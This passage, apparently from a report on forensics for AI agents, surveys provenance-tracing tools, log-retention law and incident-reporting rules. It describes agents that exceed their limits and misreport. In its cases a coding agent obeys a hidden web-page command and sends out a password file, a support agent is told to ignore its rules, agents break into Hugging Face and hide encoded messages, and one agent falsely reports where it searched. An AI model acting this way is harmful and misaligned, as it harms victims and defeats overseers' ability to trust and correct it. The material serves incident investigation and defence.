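Two possible sources are easy to check, but a program that runs for hours may have hundreds. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a user who read 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. One email contained a malicious link, and the user's browser downloaded a trojan from it. Tracing back from the trojan led to the browser, which had made 225 connections, and the log could not show which of them had delivered the file. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion. Picking the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because the browser delayed writing the file while it handled other pages.

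Lee and colleagues built a tool called BEEP that splits a program's run into smaller units. They found that all 94 long-running programs they examined were built around loops that take an input, handle it and return for the next. BEEP treats each pass through such a loop as a unit and gives it its own node in the graph. It finds the loops by running the program on sample inputs, then adds code that logs where each unit begins and when work passes from one unit to another. In the trojan case, this cut the graph from 354 arrows to 23, and the graph still led back to the right email. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

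The sample runs may never trigger some of the handovers between units. *MPI*, a later paper, points out this weakness and also finds that loops often divide a program too finely for a human reader. It instead has developers annotate the code to mark the program's main tasks, such as one browser tab or one document.

Dividing execution into units helps less with agents than with conventional programs. The obvious unit is one request to the model and the tool calls that follow. The software usually sends the conversation so far with every request, so the fiftieth unit can depend on text from all 49 before it. Sardianos and colleagues consider this a worse dependency explosion than the one that led researchers to split programs into units.

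### CLARION and the two names of a container's files

Containers also led older tracing tools to misidentify processes and files. Linux gives each container its own namespaces, which are private sets of names for processes, files and network addresses. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) describes a process numbered 3030 on the host and 10 in its container. The kernel's audit records used both numbers, so an existing tool called SPADE showed the process as two unconnected ones. SPADE also merged two separate password files, one in the container and one on the host, into one node because they had the same path.

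CLARION extends SPADE by translating between the names used inside a container and those used on the host. It stores both process IDs for each process and prefixes each file path with the container's location on the host. For network connections, it records each container address with the host address the kernel converts it to. It also marks which processes belong to which container.

Chen and colleagues staged three attacks using known flaws in Docker, a widely used container system, and compared the graphs that two tools, SPADE and CLARION, produced. For two of the attacks, SPADE's graph was disconnected between important steps, while CLARION's stayed connected. Both tools produced nearly the same graph for the third attack, but only CLARION showed that the malicious process was inside a container.

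They also ran ordinary server software on three container systems and counted SPADE's errors. These are the results for four copies of the nginx web server:

| Container system | Erroneous arrows in SPADE's graph | Disconnected pieces with SPADE | Disconnected pieces with CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 7,492 | 49 | 31 |
| rkt | 65,022 | 66 | 36 |
| Mesos | 30,304 | 30 | 22 |

The error counts cover only process creation and file access, so SPADE's true error totals were probably higher. The counts provide little evidence about CLARION's own accuracy, which would have to be measured against an independent list of what happened.

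CLARION increased container start-up time by 0.4% to 4.2% compared with SPADE alone, and by 3% to 15% compared with no auditing. The test measured only start-up, so a busy container might slow down by more or less. With CLARION, ten small services produced about 182 GB of logs in 24 hours, 4% more than with SPADE alone.

### ALASTOR and functions that no longer exist

Serverless functions created two more problems. Some older tools saved space by deleting the history of processes that had ended and left nothing behind. In a serverless system, this could remove most of the evidence. Platforms also keep a function's container for a while and reuse it for the next call, because starting a new one is slow. An intruder can leave a file there during one call and run it during a later one.

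*ALASTOR* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts a collector in every function's container. The collector records the function's requests to the kernel and passes its web traffic through a proxy. Port numbers link each web request to the process that sent it. The collector builds a small graph, and a central service regularly fetches these graphs and joins them using the platform's request logs. When a container ends, the service labels it as terminated and keeps its part of the graph.

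A test of ALASTOR used Hello, Retail!, a demonstration shop made of 13 functions, with a backdoor added to two of them. The first malicious request downloaded a script into a container. The second reached the same container, ran the script and copied the credit card database. ALASTOR's graph connected the two requests through the script. Epsagon, a commercial monitoring tool, drew the same diagram for the attack as for a normal purchase. The only oddity in Epsagon's detailed records was a function that ran for 116 milliseconds instead of a few, which looked like a performance problem.

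Datta and colleagues used ALASTOR to reconstruct the attacks they had staged, but did not measure how often it misses a real connection or reports a false one. ALASTOR slowed the shop's responses by 13.74% on average. A function that analysed large blocks of text slowed the most, taking twice as long.

ALASTOR may also lose records from a container's last moments. The design relies on a routine that sends any remaining records when the container receives a signal to stop, and it lists SIGKILL among those signals. On Linux, a process can't run any code after SIGKILL, so a collector that receives it can't send its remaining records. The collector also runs in the same container as the intruder, and the design assumes that the collector's logs are correct.

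Both systems predate the current generation of agents. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (Lim, Stelea and colleagues, 2021) continued the work on container auditing. More recent tools for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel and can copy events with little delay. ALASTOR still has difficulty with commercial platforms because its central service needs the provider's logs and cooperation.

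### Joining model traffic to kernel events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a kernel log with the agent's transcript on the machine where the agent runs. The transcript contains the agent's instructions, which are missing from the kernel log, but doesn't show what happens inside a tool call.

1. AgentSight attaches probes to the software library that encrypts the agent's traffic. It copies each request to the model just before encryption and each response just after decryption.

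2. It records when the agent's program, or any program descended from it, starts a process, opens a file or connects to the network.

3. It links a model's response to later events using three clues. The event came from the agent's family of processes, it followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or it involved a file name, address or command that was in the response.

4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

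In one test, a coding agent had to build software whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed the command and sent a password file to another server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and condensed 521 events into 37. The second model identified an attack. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues "definitively establish" causal relationships. That claim is too strong because they did not count wrong links, and a background program started by the agent could easily open a file 200 milliseconds after an unrelated response.

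The time window and the family of processes also miss delayed actions. An agent can schedule a script to run an hour later, and the system's scheduler, which is not descended from the agent, will start it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labelling each new prompt with a number and passing that number to any process that acts on the prompt, any file that process writes, and any process that later opens the file.

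In one test, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled script back to the exchange with the model that produced it. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious command into an instruction file and another session carried it out. AgentLoupe used the label on the file to connect the two sessions. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight's design would have made it miss both connections, but they had not yet compared the two tools on these attacks. They also had not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

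### Recording the links and rebuilding them later

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's software to record the links between cause and effect. It extends W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, with terms for prompts, responses, model calls and tools. A developer adds a marker to the code of each tool and a wrapper around each call to the model. The software then stores their inputs and outputs in a graph. Anything without a marker or wrapper is missing from the graph, including the programs that a marked tool starts.

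A preliminary demonstration used a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices, so one mistake can affect the rest of the object. The graph lets a researcher trace a bad layer back to the prompt and earlier decisions. The demonstration included no accuracy figures, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

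Investigators often have only an ordinary transcript from software that nobody prepared in this way. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the links from such transcripts. If one tool call returns a file name and a later call uses it, AgentTrails records an exact link. If two calls merely share a value or some search terms, it records a possible link. A language model can then propose changes, and AgentTrails rejects any that would make a later event influence an earlier one.

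AgentTrails distinguishes exact, possible and model-edited links, so an investigator can ignore the weaker ones. Wu and colleagues are testing it against 234 real dependencies that they marked by hand in ten transcripts. They call the early results promising, but the full evaluation is still under way.

### The link that the kernel does not record

Suppose page A in the supplier case announced that 40 suppliers had changed banks and listed new account numbers. The kernel's records can show that the program downloaded the page and called the function eight seconds later. In between, the program sent the page's text to the model's provider and received a tool call in return, but the kernel's records show this exchange only as encrypted data going out and coming back. Sardianos and colleagues write that influence through language has "no kernel-observable edge".

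AgentSight could show that the page's text was in the request to the model, and PROV-AGENT would draw an arrow from the prompt to the model call. Neither establishes that the text affected the model's output, because the same request also contained the instructions and the rest of the conversation.

The account numbers are better evidence. If all 40 numbers in the database match the page and appeared nowhere else in the agent's input, the agent almost certainly got them from the page. The match doesn't show why the agent used them. The page may have contained a hidden command, or an employee may have told the agent to copy any new details it found.

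The agent's stated reasons may help, but they have the weaknesses already seen in the PocketOS and Anthropic cases. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that two runs can contain identical tool calls made for different reasons. They propose a form in which the agent records, at every step, why it acted, what it concluded from the result and how its plan changed. Separate software intercepts the tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and compares them with the form. In their own deployment, one agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. Interception can expose a false account of an action like this one, but it cannot check whether the agent acted for the reason it gave.

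Asking another model to read the transcript and pick the decisive step works poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best method picked the right step in only about 14% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures.

### Changing the text and running the agent again

*Causal Agent Replay* instead changes a suspected cause and reruns the steps that follow, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they resampled transcripts. In the supplier case, an investigator could replace page A with a harmless page of similar length and run each version many times with simulated tools. These results are invented:

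| What the model received | Runs that overwrote the details |
|---|---|
| Page A and the original instructions | 90 of 100 |
| A harmless page and the original instructions | 5 of 100 |
| Page A and neutral instructions | 2 of 100 |
| A harmless page and neutral instructions | 0 of 100 |

Replacing the page lowers the rate by 85 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78 to 92. Replacing the instructions lowers it by 88 points. The two effects add up to far more than the original 90% because the damage usually occurred only when both were present. An investigator who tested only one of them would blame only the person responsible for it, either the page's owner or the employee who wrote the instructions.

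According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, Causal Agent Replay handles overlapping causes with Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Adding page A first raises the rate from 0 to 2%, and adding it after the instructions raises it from 5% to 90%, so its value is (2 + 85) ÷ 2 = 43.5 points. The instructions get (5 + 88) ÷ 2 = 46.5 points, and the two values add up to 90. Shapley values divide the effect consistently, but they do not determine who was more at fault.

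It also matters which step an investigator tests. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, then calls the refund tool. The paper sensibly argues that blaming the tool call would be a mistake, since the call only carried out the earlier decision. But removing either step would prevent the refund, so a test that checks only whether the outcome changes would count both as causes. An investigator has to test earlier steps too, and look for the point after which the outcome was nearly certain.

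*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model to suggest corrected versions of a step and checks whether any of them turns failure into success. A correction late in the run may repair a mistake made much earlier. In that case, the corrected step is a good place for a safeguard but not necessarily where the problem began.

The central claim of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) is that tracing a failure to something in an agent's history requires actually rerunning the agent with that history changed. This seems right for claims about how much a piece of text mattered. But a rerun measures how the model tends to behave in a reconstructed situation, and it requires the same model, which may no longer be available.

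### HANSARD's rules for claiming a cause

Sardianos and colleagues would limit an investigator's claims to what the available evidence supports. Their proposal, HANSARD, would use software that the agents can't control to record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. An agent's explanation of its own behavior would appear in the causal graph with no arrows leading from it. Before the system starts work, its operator would publish a signed list of what will and won't be recorded.

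| Evidence | What it would allow an investigator to claim |
|---|---|
| A plausible reading of the transcript | A hypothesis |
| A protected record with no gaps | What the record contains |
| The same, plus reruns with the suspected cause removed | A cause |
| The same, confirmed by records from separate organisations | Which person or company was responsible |

Nobody has yet built or measured the whole proposed system. The scale would prevent many overconfident accusations, but it is stricter than necessary. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so on this scale they could not claim to know why the agents attacked, even though the order of events gave them reasonable evidence of the motive.

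HANSARD also addresses a problem that arises when several agents can do the same job. If one agent overwrites the bank details and another would have done so in its absence, removing either one changes almost nothing, and a simple test finds no cause. Sardianos and colleagues compare the effect of removing each agent separately with the effect of removing them all:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) ÷ effect of removing all agents

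If removing either of two agents alone prevents the damage in 5% of reruns and removing both prevents it every time, ρ is (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) ÷ 1 = 0.9. A value near 1 means the group mattered much more than any single member. If the two agents work in sequence and the damage requires both, ρ is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 1 = −1. To find the role of one agent in the first case, an investigator can keep the other inactive, as it was in the original run, and repeat the test.

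In the Hugging Face attack, once hundreds of agents had reused one agent's method, removing any one of them would probably have changed little. But a company may run spare agents for reliability, which also produces a high ρ, so a high ρ is not evidence that anyone tried to hide responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested ρ on mixed cases.

### Dropped events, shared tools and other companies

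One lost event can split a graph in two. If the sensor in the supplier case had missed the call at 02:14:12, a trace from the bank details would have stopped at the function and never reached the agent. The cloud provider's audit log might supply the missing call, but only if the customer had chosen to record function calls. Losses are most likely when a machine is busiest. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks that overload the system until it misses events. AgentLoupe marks the messages it captured only in part.

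HANSARD would number the entries from each recording point, so an investigator who finds entries 41, 42 and 44 would know that entry 43 is missing. But an action that never passed a recording point has no number, so an unbroken sequence does not mean that every action was recorded.

Shared tools bring back dependency explosion. Suppose the invoice agent and the contacts agent both use one database connector that runs all day. In a graph built from kernel events, both agents have arrows to the connector, and the connector has an arrow to every record it changes, so the graph doesn't show which agent caused which change. To link them, the connector has to store a label for the run with each request and the resulting change, much as AWS carries a source identity from one role to the next. Similarly, if two agents add lines to a shared file that keeps only the latest label, the first agent's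 contribution disappears from the trace.

Kernel labels also do not extend beyond a single machine. ALASTOR could follow requests between containers because one gateway logged them all, but separate companies have no common gateway. According to Sardianos and colleagues, MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in auditing. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, provides only an identifier for matching related messages. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each company regularly publish fingerprints of its log and disclose the contents only under legal process. An investigator could then check that a company had not altered an entry before handing it over.

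Even with such an arrangement, the supplier would need its own copy of page A, because nobody can repeat the test without the text the agent read. The transcript contains that text only if the software saved the full result of the download.

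## How long records are kept by default, by contract and by law

In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its email. It detected them largely because it had paid Microsoft for an extra log. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into the cloud mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The evidence available to investigators depended on which records a cloud provider had kept, and for which customers. No AI agent took part, but the same problem recurs in agent cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, traces the evidence from one victim to the next in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

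### What the logs revealed about Storm-0558

The extra log, MailItemsAccessed, records access to mailboxes. The State Department had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise an alert when the log showed unusual access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated when it went off on 16 June and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later imitated the intruders' method and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

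Few other victims, if any, had bought the premium licence that included the log. The licence alone would not have been enough, because the log was very large and few organisations analysed it in detail.

Microsoft switched on the log for the victims it identified, but it recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed and taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce could not fully examine the earlier period itself because it lacked the licence, so Microsoft had never collected the detailed records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

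The start of the intrusion is also uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's alert was 17 May, so the earliest known activity is about as old as the oldest logs Microsoft would still have had. However, Microsoft found that the group had set up its servers only days before the first malicious activity, which supports a mid-May start unless the group had used other servers before.

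The biggest gap concerns how the intruders got the signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that they used to forge login tokens. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump (a copy of memory that a computer saves when it fails), which the group could have accessed during an earlier intrusion in 2021. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft because of its log retention policies. It later admitted to the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it corrected its public statement in March 2024. Logs from 2021 might have settled the question, but only if the theft happened that year on a machine that recorded it.

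Investigators got some of their best evidence from other sources. On 21 June the US government used legal process to obtain a disk image of a server the intruders had rented. The image came from their hosting company and helped reveal another compromised account. Microsoft also got evidence from the stolen key after disabling it. Legitimate systems no longer signed tokens with that key, so every further attempt to use it came from the intruders.

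The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. Microsoft has since made this log available to standard customers and extended their default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

### Defaults, options and duties

A retention period may be a default, an option the customer must select or negotiate, or a duty imposed by law or government order. The periods below for three AI companies come from their 2025 terms. The companies revise their terms often, so a customer should check its own contract.

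| Record | How long it lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes event messages | 1 hour | Default, which the cluster's operator can change |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Default |
| CloudTrail logs copied to the customer's storage | As long as the customer chooses | Option |
| Microsoft's standard audit log | 180 days | Default |
| OpenAI's copy of API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Default |
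| Anthropic's copy of API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Default |
| Google's copy of Gemini API prompts and answers | 55 days | Default |
| The same copies under a zero-retention agreement | Not stored after the answer, with exceptions | Option |
| Logs of US federal agencies | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | Duty |
| Logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | At least 6 months | Duty, from December 2027 at the earliest |

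The 90-day event history covers only management events, so it would omit the function call in the supplier case.

AI companies keep prompts and answers mainly to detect abuse, and they keep some for longer, for instance when a safety system flags a conversation. Customers usually cannot download these copies for their own investigations, so an operator that wants a transcript has to save its own.

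A hospital or bank may reasonably sign a zero-retention agreement so that confidential text doesn't remain on the provider's servers. But if its agent stores the only transcript in a sandbox, that transcript is lost when the sandbox disappears, because the provider has no copy.

A court can override a default retention period with a legal hold, an instruction to suspend normal deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, and this general obligation lasted until late September. The order did not preserve text sent under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored copy.

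### Why reporting is different from preserving

A duty to report requires a company to tell an authority or a victim what happened. The company can comply by sending a form on time, even if it has already deleted the transcript. A separate duty to preserve requires it to keep the records that would let somebody check its account.

In the United States, most duties to preserve records begin only after somebody suspects a problem. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records, and federal courts can penalise it for losing them. Under the Stored Communications Act, government investigators can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and renew the request for another 90. In the supplier case, the container was gone long before anybody noticed the payment, so neither rule would have saved it.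 Both could still preserve CloudTrail logs and the AI provider's copy of the prompts if the company or the investigators acted within days.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates a duty to keep logs before anything goes wrong, but only for high-risk AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

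| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep those logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep those logs for at least six months, if they are under its control |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to national authorities and investigate them |

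The logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The article prescribes specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems. A recruitment agent could plausibly comply with a log that omits the full text of its tool calls, so a compliant log may not show exactly what the agent did.

Article 19 and Article 26(6) both set a six-month minimum for keeping logs. The period must suit the system's purpose, so a system whose mistakes normally take a year to surface may need longer. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so if a tool supplier holds the only log of what its tool did, neither article obliges the agent's provider or deployer to obtain a copy.

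High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The Act lists the first in Annex III, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The second, listed in Annex I, is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. An agent that maintains supplier records would not normally belong to either group, nor would the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Most of the agents in the incidents of 2025 and 2026 would therefore fall outside the six-month rule.

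The developers of the largest models have separate duties. The European Commission (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for these providers adds that they should keep incident documentation for at least five years. That is generous, but it covers only what a provider gathers about an incident it has recognised, not the millions of transcripts in which nobody has noticed anything.

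#### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk logging duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by amending the AI Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to an unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the applicable date may also have a grace period until its design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified who qualifies.

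Article 73 is harder to date because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, following the original timetable. But the article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, so it can have little practical effect before then, even if it is formally in force.

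#### Informing the authorities before altering the system

Once Article 73 of the EU AI Act has practical effect, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between the incident and its system. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

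The first report may be incomplete. The European Commission's *Article 73* then requires the provider to investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

This rule is the closest Article 73 comes to a duty to preserve. The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The rule refers to investigations, so it is less clear whether it also covers emergency containment. OpenAI wiped compromised machines in July to shut out its agents, and a provider doing the same under Article 73 could argue that this was containment, not investigation. Copying the machines first would avoid the argument, but the rule doesn't require a copy. It also can't help with a container that ended before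 anyone knew there was an incident.

### Logs of US federal agencies

US federal agencies have had a general duty to keep logs since 2021, but the required retention period recently became much shorter. *M-21-31*, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, required agencies to raise their logging standards and give relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request. Agencies had to keep most logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. Splunk, which sells log software to agencies, calls this the "strict 30-month retention rule" and tells customers that it no longer applies.

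The budget office's director rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), on the grounds that storing vast quantities of logs without clear utility had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Detailed logs take a lot of space. The ten small services in the CLARION test produced about 182 GB a day, which comes to 66 terabytes over 12 months and 166 over 30.

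Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable data at once, while retrievable data may first need restoring from an archive. The logs must have accurate, synchronised timestamps and show which identity performed an operation, what it changed or destroyed, and how its privileges changed. These requirements also cover systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems.

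The memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Every agency must reach the "Advanced" maturity level by about mid-2027, but that level requires only three months of searchable logs. Only the "Optimal" level requires six months, and it has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet its maturity target while falling short of the memorandum's six-month minimum.

Its measure of coverage also suits long-lived machines better than agents. At the Advanced level, an agency needs the required logs from 90% of the hardware and software in its inventory, which it must update daily. A container that runs for a minute may never appear in a daily inventory, so its missing logs would not lower the agency's coverage.

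CISA published a logging design guide in August. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a connected log source can still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks important details or survives only as a summary. CISA advises agencies to decide separately which records must be searchable, which can go to cheaper storage, and which need protection from any change because they may serve as evidence. It also treats an AI system's analysis as derived data and tells agencies to keep it linked to the original record. Under this guidance, for example, Hugging Face's AI-built timeline would not replace the recovered log.

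### The October 2026 guidance on rogue agents

The US government has so far issued advice to the companies that build and test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the guidance especially concerns unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, a description that fits OpenAI's July test well.

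The guidance's fifth practice is collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and its sixth is shutting down undesired activity. Three others cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Because the guidance is voluntary, it creates no duty to report or to preserve evidence.

Its security recommendations include using single-use infrastructure where possible, to stop agents from coordinating without permission. An agent that starts each task in an empty environment can't leave notes there for the next agent, but its files are also lost when the task ends, which makes evidence harder to preserve. A company that follows this advice has to export the evidence while the agent is working.

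The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as instructed whether the instruction came from the operator or from an outsider's hidden command. In the supplier case, the same 40 changes could be a control incident if the agent misjudged its task, but not if it was following a hidden command on page A. A company without the transcript or the text of page A couldn't tell whether the definition applied.

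Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, companies should set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to learn why it had been attacked, and a voluntary practice gives victims no right to such records.

More detailed advice may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting in May, lists evidence collection and an update of NIST's main incident response guide as future work.

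### Incident reports in California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

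The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could plausibly argue that its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Faster reporting indirectly helps preserve evidence, because officials or victims who hear within three days can ask for records before they are deleted under a 30-day policy.

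Neither law sets a retention period for transcripts, container data or cloud logs. California's SB 53 does require a developer that removes confidential passages from its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years.

### An incident found seven months later

Suppose the supplier agent overwrote the bank details on 3 May 2026 and the company discovered it on 3 December, 214 days later. The company had left every setting at its default.

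| Record | Last day available | Position on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes event messages | 3 May | Gone |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's copy of the prompts | 2 June at the latest | Gone, unless an exception applied |
| CloudTrail event history | 1 August | Gone |
| A log under the EU's six-month minimum, had it applied | 3 November | Possibly deleted, quite lawfully |
| A log under the US federal rules, had they applied | 3 May 2027 | Retrievable from an archive |

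The database would still hold the wrong account numbers, and the bank would have a record of the payments. But the company probably could not establish that an agent had made the change, let alone why. It could still have the CloudTrail logs and the transcripts if it had saved both to its own storage.

An incident can realistically go undiscovered for seven months. Anthropic did not discover Claude's January break-in at a real organisation until August 2026, and it could do so only because it still had the transcript. A six-month deletion policy would have removed the transcript by then. The organisation's own logs may well have expired by August, in which case the transcript was the only detailed account left.

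Even where the EU rules apply in full, a provider can have a duty to report and investigate an incident after its duty to keep the log has ended. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly rejects every applicant over 50 on 3 May 2028, and its provider finds out on 3 December. This could be a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If so, the provider would have to report it by 18 December at the latest. But it could have deleted the log in early November, unless the system's purpose called for a longer period.

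### Privacy and stored secrets

These examples are reasons for keeping records for at least a year, but an agent's transcript can contain almost anything, including customers' messages, medical details, passwords and whole documents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that a transcript might be useful one day would be a weak justification for keeping all of it indefinitely. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims.

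Those exceptions are much easier to use after an incident, when the organisation can identify the relevant records and explain why it needs them. Before an incident, it has to justify keeping records about many people who will never be involved in one. Keeping records for a year is therefore easier to justify for a log of times, tool names and identities than for the full text of every conversation.

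Longer retention also makes a theft more damaging. An intruder who copies a 12-month archive gets about 12 times as much private text as one who copies a 30-day archive. Old passwords and keys add less to the damage because temporary ones expire. Permanent keys may still work, though, and Crane's forgotten Railway token shows how easily one can end up in an unrelated file.

Removing secrets before storage reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A filter based on plain text search would have missed three-quarters of the secrets that Hugging Face's team eventually found, because the agent had encoded its messages. A filter that deleted every unreadable block would have removed those secrets, along with the messages that the investigators later decoded.

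## The record an AI incident investigation would need

Logs kept for a year can still omit the parent agent, the credential or the text the model read. Two proposals describe what investigators should be able to obtain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information that would test each one. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* starts from the questions an outside investigation should answer. A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. METR published the proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

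### Causes and the information that would reveal them

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Possible cause in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the surrounding software | The software passed the text of page A to the model without checking it for commands |
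| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent met | Page A contained a hidden command |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model treated the command as part of its task |

Here, "cognitive error" means a visible flaw in what the agent produced or did, and does not imply that the agent thinks like a human. One incident can have causes in all three classes, and each class needs a different fix.

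The paper then lists 18 kinds of information in a table and marks which classes each helps to identify. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and log details such as timestamps help with all three classes. So do the exact configuration and access to the model, though mainly for reruns. The other 13 help with one class each. The table doesn't mark users' prompts as helping to identify cognitive errors, which must be a mistake, since nobody can tell whether an agent misread a request without seeing the request.

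Ezell and colleagues apply the classes to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information was enough to suggest a cause in each class. It was not enough to determine whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need Copilot's intermediate prompts and reasoning to determine that.

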